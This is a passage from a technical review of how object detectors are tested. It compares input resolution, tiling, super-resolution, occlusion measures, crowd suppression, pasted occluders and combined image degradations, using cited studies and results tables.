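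Input size mattered more than model size. Increasing the input from 416 to 1,280 pixels with a tenth of the training images improved mAP50 per megabyte of model as much as using all 8,977 images at low resolution. The smallest model reached an mAP50 of 0.459, almost equal to the best. Many of the images came from drones and were at least 3,840 pixels wide, so a 416-pixel input discarded most of their detail. A larger input would help less with footage that is already close to the detector's input size.

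Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels in the input, so an image 1,280 pixels on each side requires about 9.5 times as much computation as one 416 pixels on each side. These results suggest that a developer can offset some of that increase by choosing a smaller model.

Tiling cuts the image into overlapping pieces at full resolution, runs the detector on each piece and merges the boxes with non-maximum suppression. It is unavoidable for satellite images, which may be 16,000 pixels wide. Van Etten used tiles of 416 pixels with an overlap of 15%, or about 2,100 tiles for an image of that size. On one graphics processor, the method covered about 32 square kilometres per minute, and cutting and merging roughly doubled the time.

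For the roadside camera, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs eight overlapping tiles of 640 pixels. The pedestrian at 50 metres stays 68 pixels tall instead of shrinking to 23, but the detector has to run eight times per frame. Tiling also introduces three problems that a test should check:

- An object taller or wider than the overlap, here about 96 pixels, can fall across a seam so that no tile contains all of it. The overlap should exceed the largest object that the tiles have to find, and an extra run on the whole reduced frame can cover larger ones.
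- A box around the upper half of a person has an IoU of 0.5 with the full box. If non-maximum suppression deletes only boxes with a higher overlap, it keeps both and counts the person twice.
- Each tile is another opportunity for a false detection. A detector that produces one false box per 100 runs would produce eight per 100 frames, so the confidence threshold may have to rise, which reduces recall.

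Enlarging a whole image to find small objects spends much of the extra computation on empty background. Singh and colleagues calculated that small objects make up 40% of all objects in COCO but cover 0.3% of the image area, and that enlarging every image threefold takes nine times the computation. Their AutoFocus method first processes a coarse version of the image to predict which regions contain small objects, then enlarges and searches only those regions. This made detection 2.5 to 5 times faster than processing the full set of scales. However, if the coarse pass fails to mark the region around a distant pedestrian, AutoFocus never enlarges or searches that region.

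### Super-resolution

Tiling can't help when the camera captured too little detail. Super-resolution software enlarges an image and fills in detail it has learned to associate with similar patterns. Shermeyer and Van Etten tried two methods on the xView images: VDSR, a 20-layer convolutional network, and RFSR, a simpler method based on decision trees. They retrained YOLT on the output of each. The table shows mAP by the resolution of the image before enhancement, with error margins of one standard error.

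| Input to YOLT | 30 cm | 60 cm | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 4.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| RFSR, enlarged 2× | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.01 |
| VDSR, enlarged 2× | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| VDSR, enlarged 4× | – | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |

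Super-resolution helped most when the images were already sharp, and did little at resolutions of 1.2 metres or coarser, where detection is hardest. Higher image quality also didn't guarantee better detection. When VDSR doubled the resolution of the 4.8-metre images, their PSNR was 6 dB higher than with ordinary interpolation, but mAP rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

The gains are also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The improvement from 0.53 to 0.60 is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Of the YOLT results, only the fourfold enlargement from 60 cm clearly passes that threshold, at 2.8. These calculations treat the scores as independent, even though they come from the same test images, so a paired analysis might give a firmer answer. SSD gained more, rising from 0.30 to 0.41 with VDSR at 30 cm, but still scored lower than YOLT did on the original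 images.

VDSR took 0.16 seconds to process an image of 544 by 544 pixels on an NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics processor, about eight times as long as YOLT needed for a tile of similar size. At that speed, a full frame from the roadside camera would take more than a second. Doubling the width and height also gives the detector four times as many pixels to process. Newer hardware and networks may be faster, but a network that generates more convincing detail could make a litter bin look more like a person.

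The experiment does not show whether the added detail helped. Enlarging an image makes objects cover more cells, and the RetinaNet scores at 400 and 800 pixels indicate that this alone is enough to improve detection. Shermeyer and Van Etten did not compare their results with those of YOLT trained on images enlarged by ordinary interpolation. A new test of super-resolution should include this comparison, with the same enlargement and retraining, because interpolation takes almost no compute.

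## Measuring the effect of partial occlusion

Partial occlusion hides some parts of an object completely and leaves the rest as sharp as before, whereas low resolution removes detail from every part. Testers measure occlusion by its level, the share of the object that other things hide from the camera. But they calculate that share in different ways, so the same pedestrian can be classed as lightly occluded in one dataset and heavily occluded in another.

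### How to calculate the occlusion level

Suppose a pedestrian is 170 pixels tall and covers 5,500 pixels of a bounding box 70 pixels wide. In one image, a parked car hides the lowest 55 rows of the box. In another, a pole 12 pixels wide runs down the middle of the pedestrian's body.

| Measure | Behind the car | Behind the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of box area | 32% | 0% |
| Share of silhouette | 22% | 28% |
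| Share of body parts | 36% | 0% |

The box measure compares a box around the visible part of the person with a box around the whole body:

occlusion level = 1 − visible box area ÷ full box area

CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, uses this measure. It gives 0% for the pole because parts of the body show on both sides, making the visible box as large as the full one. The silhouette measure counts the pixels inside the person's outline that the occluder covers, which is 1,200 for the car and 1,540 for the pole.

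*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) counts body parts instead. The software looks for 17 points on the body, such as shoulders and knees. It gives each body part a fixed share, adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns: 9% for the head, 18% for each half of the torso, 9% for each half of a leg and 4.5% for each half of an arm. Half a leg counts as visible only if the joints at both ends are visible. The car hides the knees, so both legs count as fully hidden, although most of the thighs are in view. If the car hid 10 fewer rows, the knees would reappear and the occlusion level would drop from 36% to 18%.

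On 200 images with pasted occluders, the body-part measure followed the silhouette share more closely than the CityPersons measure did. (The paper's formulas for the other two measures give the visible share, so the result has to be subtracted from 1.)

Datasets define levels of occlusion differently. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden counts as having low occlusion in EuroCity Persons, partial occlusion in the Tsinghua-Daimler cyclist dataset, and heavy occlusion in CityPersons and Caltech Pedestrian. KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, has no percentages because its annotators judged each person by eye. Two papers that report recall on "heavily occluded" pedestrians may therefore cover people hidden to quite different degrees.

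COCO's outlines cover only the visible part of each object, so they don't show how much is hidden. For *COCO-OLAC* (2024), people estimated the hidden area by eye in 35,000 COCO images. Pathak and colleagues used a measure that needs only bounding boxes. They added up the IoUs of all overlapping pairs in an image and divided the sum by the area those boxes cover. However, overlapping boxes don't show which object is in front, and the measure misses occlusion by anything unlabelled, such as a wall.

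### What hides the object, and what the box should cover

A pedestrian may stand behind an object of another class, such as a car, or behind other pedestrians in a crowd. The image border can also cut off part of a person, and datasets usually label this separately as truncation. These cases need separate scores because they cause different errors. Unlike a car door, another pedestrian's arm looks like part of a pedestrian, and in a crowd non-maximum suppression can also delete correct boxes.

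The type of occluder sometimes makes little difference to the miss rate. In *YOLOv11-Litchi* (2025), a study of litchi fruit photographed from drones, YOLOv11s missed 19.4% of the fruit behind other fruit and 18.7% of the fruit behind leaves or branches. YOLOv10s missed 18.3% and 19.7%, respectively.

The labels also have to use the same box convention as the detector's training data. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of an object, whereas KITTI's cover the whole object, including any hidden part. Suppose something hides the lowest 60% of a person's full-extent box. A detector trained on COCO may draw a perfect box around the visible 40%, but its IoU with the full-extent label is only 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 the scoring code records a miss and a false detection. The same happens for anyone who is more than half hidden in this way, or more than a quarter hidden if the threshold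 is 0.75.

### Seven detectors from 0% to 99%

Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, used the body-part measure to test seven detectors over almost the whole range of occlusion. They collected 724 images with 820 people, some behind real obstacles and some behind objects pasted into the picture. Each ten-point band of occlusion, such as 50–59%, contains at least 55 people. The detectors were all trained on COCO, with no extra training on occluded people.

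Accuracy fell as occlusion rose. The share of people found generally began to drop clearly above 50% occlusion, though for RetinaNet the drop began above 30%. Over the whole set, CenterNet, which predicts an object's centre and then its size, had the highest mAP at 53.3. SSDlite followed at 46.4, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, R-FCN and SSD scored between 39.8 and 41.2, and RetinaNet was last at 36.1. CenterNet did best up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN did best above that. The number of misses in each occlusion band appears only in charts.

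SSD and SSDlite found the most people at high occlusion levels, but they also produced about 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. In one picture, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 88%. SSD returned 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of about 20%. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, SSD would have missed that person. Its high detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a working system. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false detections.

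The fall above 50% also needs checking, because Gilroy and colleagues don't state whether their labelled boxes cover the visible part or the whole body. If they cover the whole body, some of the misses would come from the box convention described above. The bands also contain few people. With 55 people and a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±13 percentage points.

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) trained YOLOv8x on KITTI and tested it on 709 other pedestrians from the same dataset. The detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded ones and 27% of the largely occluded ones. It had learned to draw boxes around a person's full extent, including hidden parts, and its median box for a largely occluded person was within 1% of the correct height. But 15% of the boxes for largely occluded people were more than 10% too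 short, compared with 1% for fully visible people.

A 27% miss rate would be a clear failure for the roadside camera that has to find 90% of pedestrians, even though the average over all pedestrians might pass. Distance accounts for some of the misses, because the occluded pedestrians that the detector found were on average 16.9 metres away, compared with 13.2 metres for the visible ones. A tester can separate the effects of distance and occlusion by comparing visible and occluded people of the same full height in pixels.

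### Hiding the object and its surroundings separately

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, independently varied how much of an object and how much of its background were covered, two things that usually change together. They pasted people, animals and plants over pictures of six kinds of vehicle, each scaled to 224 pixels. The occluders covered 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the vehicle and 0–20%, 20–40% or 40–60% of the background around it.

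Their own detector, CompositionalNet, recognises an object from its parts. For each class and viewpoint, it learns which image features to expect at each position relative to the object's centre. At test time it explains each position either as part of the object or as an occluder, whichever fits better, so a dog in front of a car door isn't evidence against the car. The visible parts then vote for the centre and two opposite corners of the box, which lets the detector place a corner that it can't see. A weight ω sets the influence of the background:

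likelihood = ω × context model + (1 − ω) × object model

The table shows the results on a scale of 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is the result with 0–20% of the background covered, and the second is the result with 40–60% covered. CutOut is a training method that blanks out parts of the images. Region proposals are the candidate boxes that Faster R-CNN's first stage produces.

| Detector | Nothing hidden | Vehicle 20–40% hidden | 40–60% | 60–80% |
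|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 | 88.8 → 83.6 | 72.9 → 60.7 | 46.3 → 27.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with CutOut | 97.4 | 89.5 → 89.2 | 76.7 → 67.8 | 54.2 → 37.5 |
| CompositionalNet, region proposals, ω = 0 | 73.1 | 67.0 → 66.1 | 59.4 → 58.6 | 47.9 → 46.5 |
| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0.5 | 91.7 | 85.8 → 86.5 | 78.0 → 77.9 | 61.8 → 59.8 |
| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0.2 | 92.6 | 87.9 → 88.6 | 82.2 → 81.1 | 71.5 → 68.2 |
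| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0 | 94.0 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 82.5 → 80.7 | 72.0 → 66.8 |

With the vehicle 60–80% hidden, Faster R-CNN lost another 19 points when the occluders also covered more of the background. A test that covers only the object therefore underestimates the effect of real clutter. In the hardest case, replacing Faster R-CNN's classifier with CompositionalNet raised the score from 27.0 to 46.5, and replacing the region proposals with corner voting raised it to 66.8, so poor classification and poor boxes contributed about equally to its failures.

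Wang and colleagues then tested real occlusion with OccludedCOCO, a set of 3,678 COCO images they selected and sorted by hand. The detectors were trained on unoccluded vehicles, except for the version of Faster R-CNN trained on images with pasted occluders and the one trained with CutOut.

| Occlusion | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with CutOut | Faster R-CNN with pasted occluders | CompositionalNet, ω = 0.2 | CompositionalNet, ω = 0 |
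|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, level 1 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 91.8 |
| Light, level 2 | 66.1 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Heavy, level 1 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Heavy, level 2 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 65.4 | 61.1 |
| Heavy, level 3 | 24.6 | 33.3 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The abstract reports gains over plain Faster R-CNN of 41 points on the artificial images and 35 on the real ones. A developer would care about the comparison with a Faster R-CNN that was also trained with occluders, where the advantage on the hardest real images shrinks to 14 points.

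The scoring was lenient too. Most images contain a single object of a given class, and only the detector's most confident box counts, so false detections elsewhere don't lower the score. Vehicles are also rigid, so the positions of their parts are easier to predict than a pedestrian's. The results are good evidence that background clutter matters, but they don't show that a part-based detector would beat a current one on a busy street.

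An earlier part-based method had a much smaller advantage. *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) tested a voting method for finding individual vehicle parts, such as wheels. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, the voting method had a mean AP of 20.1, compared with 19.2 for Faster R-CNN. With nothing hidden, it had a lower mean AP than Faster R-CNN, 53.1 compared with 58.0.

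### Occluded COCO and Separated COCO

Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, built larger test sets of real occlusion without sorting images by hand. (Their Occluded COCO is not the OccludedCOCO of the vehicle tests.) They started from COCO's 5,000 validation images and the outlines of the visible parts:

1. Train a network to complete partly hidden shapes, by pasting COCO objects over one another and asking it to restore the covered area.
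2. For two touching objects, A and B, complete both shapes. If the completed A overlaps the visible B more than the completed B overlaps the visible A, then A is probably behind.
3. Estimate the average distance of each object with a second network. Keep the pair only if A is also further away.
4. Check whether the visible outline of each object is in one piece. If an occluder splits it, as a lamp post might split a car, the object goes into Separated COCO. If it is in one piece and step 3 has confirmed an occluder, it goes into Occluded COCO.

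Occluded COCO contains 5,550 objects and Separated COCO 3,522. An object counts as detected if the detector returns an outline with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU above 0.75 with the true outline. The table shows recall for detectors with and without a "plugin", an added module that predicts the outlines of the object, whatever is in front of it and whatever is behind it.

| Detector | Occluded COCO | With plugin | Separated COCO | With plugin |
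|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 58.8% | 62.0% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-S | 61.1% | 62.6% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | 62.9% | 63.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |

Split objects are much harder to detect, and a stronger backbone hardly narrows the gap. But some of the gap may come from the strict scoring. A detector that outlines only the front half of a car behind a lamp post has found the car, but its detection fails the IoU threshold of 0.75. Zhan and colleagues also give no recall for unobstructed objects scored the same way, so the table doesn't show how much occlusion reduces accuracy.

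The plugin's gains are modest for the computation it requires. Adding it to the Swin-T model more than doubled the operations per image, from 264 to 583 billion. Switching to the larger Swin-S backbone without the plugin took 354 billion operations and improved recall by more than half as much.

Both sets require detectors that draw outlines, which excludes the usual versions of YOLO and RT-DETR. A tester could score those detectors on the same objects using boxes, but the results wouldn't be comparable with those in the table. Neither set includes occlusion percentages, so testers can't use them to plot accuracy against occlusion level.

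### How suppression loses people in a crowd

Suppose two people stand close together, one slightly behind the other. Their full-extent boxes are each 40 pixels wide and have the same height. The second box is 10 pixels to the right of the first, so their IoU is (40 − 10) ÷ (40 + 10), or 0.6. The detector finds both people and also returns two extra boxes around the first person.

| Box | Confidence | IoU with the first person's box |
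|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.95 | – |
| Second person | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Duplicate, 4 pixels to the left | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Duplicate, 8 pixels to the left | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Non-maximum suppression with an intersection over union (IoU) limit of 0.5 keeps only one box when two people's boxes overlap by more than that, and deletes the other person's box along with the duplicates. Lowering the confidence threshold can't recover the missed detection, because suppression has already removed the box.

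| Suppression limit | Boxes left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2/2 | 2/4 |

A limit of 0.65 gives the right answer here, but a limit below 0.60 would remove the second person, and one above 0.67 would keep a duplicate. If the second person stood 7 pixels from the first instead of 10, their IoU would be 0.70, higher than one duplicate's, so no limit would keep both people and delete both duplicates. Duplicates may be harmless if the system only has to brake for pedestrians, but they make a count of pedestrians too high.

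Soft-NMS, a 2017 variant of NMS, lowers the confidence of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In its simplest form it multiplies the score by 1 − IoU, so the second person's score falls from 0.85 to 0.34 and the scores of both duplicates fall below 0.2. A confidence threshold of 0.3 would keep both people and remove the duplicates, but a threshold of 0.5 would still remove the second person.

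Another variant compares visible parts. The second person's visible part is a strip 10 pixels wide that doesn't overlap the first person's box. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) describes a method of this type, R²NMS, for crowded scenes. It works only if the detector can locate both the visible part and the whole body.

The best suppression limit can differ between classes. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) tested a roadside lidar. Raising the limit for pedestrians alone from 0.3 to 0.7 increased overall mAP from 0.075 to 0.430, and turning suppression off reduced it to 0.038. The paper attributes the gain to people standing less than a metre apart. But two boxes 0.7 metres wide reach an IoU of 0.3 only when their centres are within about 38 cm, which is closer than most people stand, so badly placed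 boxes probably explain part of the gain.

Detectors without suppression avoid the deletion because one-to-one matching in training teaches them not to return duplicates, though they don't learn this perfectly. *Order Matters* (2026) added suppression to several such detectors on CrowdHuman, a dataset of dense crowds. An overlap limit of 0.7 lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points because it deleted detections of real people. Limits of 0.8 and 0.9 typically raised AP by 0.1 to 0.2 points, evidently by removing a few remaining duplicates. Changing how the queries compete inside the network raised it more, by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

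*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO models up to YOLO27, cautions that removing suppression doesn't solve severe occlusion, because the network still has to tell two half-hidden people apart. It also notes that the number of queries is limited. The overview recommends reporting scores separately by crowd density, occlusion level, object size and overlap. For models with two output heads, such as YOLO26, a crowd test should cover both heads, since only one uses suppression.

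### Detections on the wrong object

Nearby objects of the same class can also make a detector look better than it is. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) placed a named grocery item, such as a soup can, behind a wall of 3 to 12 similar items in a robot simulator. The simulator counts exactly how many of the target's pixels the camera can see, and the paper defined the target as visible if there were at least 40.

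| Items in front | Target visible | Mean confidence of Grounding DINO | Scenes with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

With 12 items in front of the target, all the confident boxes from Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, were on neighbouring items, although the detector seemed almost unaffected by the occlusion. Even when the target was in full view, only 29% of the detector's confident boxes were on it. OWLv2, another detector, also lost the target under heavy occlusion, but its confidence fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

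Standard AP scoring catches this error because it requires each box to overlap a particular object. A test that only checks whether the detector reported a soup can, or whether its confidence stayed high, misses the error. Scoring a detector against its own output on clean images also misses it unless the tester compares the positions of the boxes.

### Pasted occluders and real ones

Pasting an occluder onto an image lets the tester compare exact pairs, with the same object fully visible and partly hidden, at any level of occlusion. Occlusion bands of 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% have become a convention. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) still uses them to test estimates of an object's orientation.

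Unlike a real occluder, a pasted one also has a sharp cut edge, lighting from another photograph and its own noise. A detector may react to these artefacts instead of the missing parts of the object. To check, the tester can paste the same occluder next to the object, where it hides none of it. Any loss in this test comes from the artefacts or the covered background. Applying the camera's blur, noise and compression after pasting makes the edges less conspicuous.

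Training data provides indirect evidence that the quality of pasting matters. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) reports an mAP of 37.4 after training on a small set of real images. Adding plain cut-and-paste images lowered it to 34.9, while adding images in which a generative model had blended the objects into the scene raised it to 50.4.

Real and pasted occluders also differ in position. In the Caltech dataset, more than 70% of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame, and the lower body was hidden far more often than the head. Occluders pasted at random hide heads as often as feet. Gilroy and colleagues found that accuracy declined with occlusion whether or not the head was visible, and concluded that the three detectors they checked didn't depend on seeing the head. However, the head was hidden in only 252 cases, or about 25 per occlusion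 band if they were evenly spread, so they could have missed a moderate effect. For a street camera, it is better to place pasted cars and bins on the ground.

Pasting solid shapes over objects also fails to reproduce occlusion by fences and foliage, which leave many small pieces of an object visible. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found that this kind of occlusion greatly reduced the accuracy of image classifiers compared with humans, especially classifiers with convolutional backbones.

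Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered 573 computer-generated street scenes twice, with and without the occluding objects, and counted each pedestrian's pixels in both versions. The two counts give the exact share of each pedestrian's silhouette that is visible, with occluders in plausible places, but the images are synthetic. Staged recordings from a fixed roadside camera can provide the same comparison in real images. A person stands at a marked spot, and the crew films them with and without a parked van in front.

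### Training with occlusion

Training on occluded images helps most when the original training set has few of them. In the vehicle tests, Faster R-CNN trained on unoccluded vehicles scored 24.6 on the hardest real images, and pasting occluders onto the training images raised that to 45.6. Onyenweaku and colleagues saw a much smaller gain with KITTI and CityPersons, which already contain many occluded pedestrians. They used GridMask, which blanks out a regular grid of squares, and Hide-and-Seek, which blanks out random patches. The table shows mAP50 on a scale of 0 to 1.

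| Training data and method | Change, all pedestrians | Change, hard cases | Score on street scenes in Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, GridMask | +0.009 | +0.041 | 0.448 → 0.415 |
| CityPersons, Hide-and-Seek | +0.001 | −0.004 | 0.736 → 0.708 |

The gain on KITTI's hard cases didn't carry over to CityPersons. Both detectors scored slightly lower on 350 new frames from Lagos, but those differences are within the variation between training runs. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried seven masking methods on each dataset, and the table shows only one for each. If they chose the best, the gain on KITTI is probably somewhat inflated. Feeding estimated depth into the detector lowered accuracy on KITTI by 0.023, and an attention module lowered it by 0.030 in a single run with a smaller model.

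### Predicting the whole object and flagging occlusion

A full-extent box makes a detection more useful, although it doesn't reveal people the detector has missed. A system can estimate a person's distance from their full height in pixels, but a box around only the visible upper body would make the person seem too far away. *Segment Anything, Even Occluded* (2025) predicts an object's complete outline from either type of box. Its training data includes 300,000 images that pair artificially occluded objects with the originals.

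Onyenweaku and colleagues used full-extent boxes to detect occlusion itself. A second network estimates the distance to every point in the image. For a visible pedestrian, the nearest surface in the box belongs to the pedestrian, so this distance agrees with the one calculated from the person's height. For an occluded pedestrian, the nearest surface usually belongs to the occluder. In one KITTI frame, the height implied a distance of 20.8 metres, while the nearest surface was at 13.6 metres. The score is a simple product:

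score = smallest depth in the box × height of the box in pixels

A low detection score suggests occlusion. In comparisons of one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian from KITTI, the visible pedestrian had the higher score 90.9% of the time. This falls to 88.8% when the test includes pedestrians the detector missed. A robot could use a low score as a signal to slow down, which would require no training labels.

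The method is not ready for cheap cameras. The depth network took more than six seconds per frame on a laptop processor, and on the team's own robot recording, the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

### Several cameras or frames

A second viewpoint can reveal a target that is hidden from the first. In He's simulated scenes, at least one of 24 camera positions always showed the target, even with 12 items in front of it. In a separate test of 40 scenes, combining the three most promising views located the target every time, while the fixed camera located it 5% of the time. These results are close to a best case because the simulated camera could move anywhere around the table and had exact depth measurements.

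Results for vehicles and fixed sensors vary more. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) combines several viewpoints to find objects in three dimensions. Its baseline also received boxes from the other viewpoints but added them to the list without fusing them. For objects at least 20% hidden, fusion raised AP from 33.3 to 38.4 on the V2X-Seq dataset and from 0.9 to 39.2 on Griffin-25M. The baseline failed almost completely on Griffin-25M, so the gain there isn't typical. On V2X-Seq, fusion also added 4.2 points for lightly occluded objects, close to the 5.1 points for more heavily hidden ones, so most of its benefit there had little to do with occlusion.

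Memory of earlier frames is cheaper than another camera but less reliable. One study tested whether a robot could recognise that its target was hidden by comparing OWLv2's current detection with the target's last known position. With perfect memory, this comparison separated hidden from visible targets moderately well, scoring 0.72 (chance is 0.5). An error of only 10 pixels in the remembered position reduced the score to 0.53, because the item in front appears at almost the same place as the target behind it.

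If a tracker on a roadside camera detects a pedestrian before they walk behind a van, it can keep predicting their position for a second or two. It can't do this for someone who was behind the van from the start, so a tracking test should score those pedestrians separately.

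## Testing conditions together and setting operating limits

A pedestrian at the far end of the roadside camera's view is often small, coarsely compressed and partly hidden by parked cars, all at once. Separate tests of these conditions can't show how the detector handles that pedestrian, because the losses don't simply add up. Suppose it finds 96% of pedestrians in clean images, 92% after compression and 90% after a reduction in resolution. The separate losses are 4 and 6 points, so one might expect 86% with both. If it actually finds 78%, the combination has cost another 8 points:

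interaction = loss with both − loss with A alone − loss with B alone

Such an interaction has a plausible cause. If compression blurs the face and hands of a pedestrian 200 pixels tall, the detector can still use the outline and the legs. A pedestrian 20 pixels tall shows so little detail that the detector needs all of it.

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured how blur and noise, alone and together, affected three small detectors, YOLOv5s, NanoDet and YOLOX-S. At a ground sample distance of 100 cm, noise alone made little difference over much of the tested range, but at 200 cm heavy noise clearly reduced performance. AP50 was far lower with the strongest blur and noise together than with either alone, and at 200 cm the combination reduced it sharply for all three detectors.

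When conditions combine, a remedy can also make some detections worse. *Exploring Resolution and Degradation Clues as Self-supervised Signal* (2022) added random blur and a random amount of noise to every COCO image. Enlarging these images improved detection of small objects but worsened detection of medium and large ones.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 12 brightness steps and a blur that averages blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. The blur reduces the noise to about 4 steps if it is applied second, but all 12 steps remain if it is applied first. Compression also removes part of the noise already in an image, but doesn't affect noise that software adds afterwards.

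A simulation should therefore apply degradations in the order they occur between the scene and the detector. Becker and colleagues recommend reporting this order in every test of combined degradations, although their own experiments apply only one degradation at a time.

### Four test plans

The table compares how much testing four plans require for three conditions: object size, compression and occlusion. Each condition has five levels plus an undamaged version, and the test set has 5,000 images.

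| Plan | Combinations | Detector runs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition at a time | 16 | 80,000 | The loss from each condition alone |
| Full grid | 216 | 1,080,000 | All interactions, and where the detector stops meeting its requirement |
| Fixed chain, with all levels rising together | 6 | 30,000 | Accuracy along one realistic path, but not which condition causes the loss |
| Random chain, one per image | Up to 216 | 5,000 | Average accuracy and unexpected failures, with too few images per combination to set a limit |

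Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Michaelis and colleagues' benchmark has 15 corruptions at five severities each, so combining them in pairs would give 2,625 damaged versions of every image, even if each pair were applied in only one order. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) kept the number manageable by using few corruptions, fixing their severity and testing only a sample of the possible orders.

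*GlobalForge* (2026) shows one way to test random chains of image operations, though for detectors of AI-generated images rather than object detectors. Each chain has one to five operations drawn from a pool of seven, each at a random strength. Operations can repeat because people often compress and resize the same picture several times. The benchmark also includes a clean set and seven single-operation sets, for a total of 13 conditions and 95,589 images. Separate scores for each chain length show how quickly accuracy falls as chains get longer.

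A "mixed" test set may apply only one degradation, at one severity, to each image, as in the round-robin plan, which Becker and colleagues also describe. This gives an average over many conditions with little testing, but it doesn't measure how degradations interact.

For a fixed camera, a sensible sequence is to test each condition alone to find where accuracy starts to fall, then test combinations in a small grid around that region. Four levels of three conditions give only 64 combinations. Random chains of conditions can then help find failures the grid missed.

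### Resolution, compression and distance

In *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects*, Hao, Pei and colleagues (2022) varied three of the conditions that matter for a street camera. They used a version of YOLOv5 that processes images at their original size and adds coarser feature maps for larger images. They tested it on images from the TJU dataset, most of them over 2,000 pixels high, and on street scenes from the EuroCity dataset, which are 1,920 × 1,024 pixels. They shrank the images, compressed them with BPG, a still-image codec based on the H.265 video standard, and measured mAP for pedestrians and riders at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

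Shrinking the TJU images to a quarter of their width and height lowered mAP from 77.7 to 58.2. Compression did no measurable harm until it had halved the file size. Accuracy then declined slowly up to a QP of 34 for TJU and 28 for EuroCity, and rapidly above those values. The larger TJU images tolerated coarser rounding, as one would expect if resolution and compression interact, but the datasets also contain different scenes, which could explain the difference.

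The best resolution depends on the file size limit. With a generous limit, detection was better on a strongly compressed large image than on a lightly compressed small one. For TJU, this reversed below about 0.1 megabytes per image, where halving the width and height before compression worked better. At 0.1 megabytes, a 12-megapixel image has about 0.07 bits per pixel, so the codec has to discard nearly all fine detail. Halving the width and height raises this to about 0.27 bits per pixel. An operator with a fixed data limit should therefore test several pairs of resolution and QP that produce the same file size, instead of choosing each setting separately.

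To measure the effect of distance, Hao and colleagues grouped EuroCity's pedestrians into 10-metre bands and set the confidence thresholds so that precision was 0.82 at resolutions of both 1,024 and 720 lines. They defined the detection range as the greatest distance with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.77. The range was 40 metres at 1,024 lines and 10 metres at 720 lines.

That fourfold difference is larger than pixel counts can explain. The original images have 1.42 times as many lines as the smaller ones, so a pedestrian at 40 metres in the originals covers as many pixels as one at 28 metres in the smaller images. The difference is probably so large because recall falls gradually with distance, so a small drop in recall greatly changes the distance at which it crosses 0.77. Grouping distances into 10-metre bands makes the change look bigger. The difference could be much smaller with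 another recall requirement.

Hao and colleagues did not combine all three conditions. They measured distance only on images without added compression, and expected similar results up to a QP of 20. The range remains unknown at the stronger compression settings that save the most data.

### Networks with lower numerical precision

Another factor is that cheap cameras often run a compressed version of the detector itself. Neural networks normally calculate with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with shorter ones, such as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. In static quantisation, developers first calibrate the network by running sample images through it to find the range of values in each layer. When the detector is later used, any value outside that range is set to the nearest end of the range. Noisy images might produce more such values, so bad input could plausibly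 affect a quantised detector more than an unquantised one.

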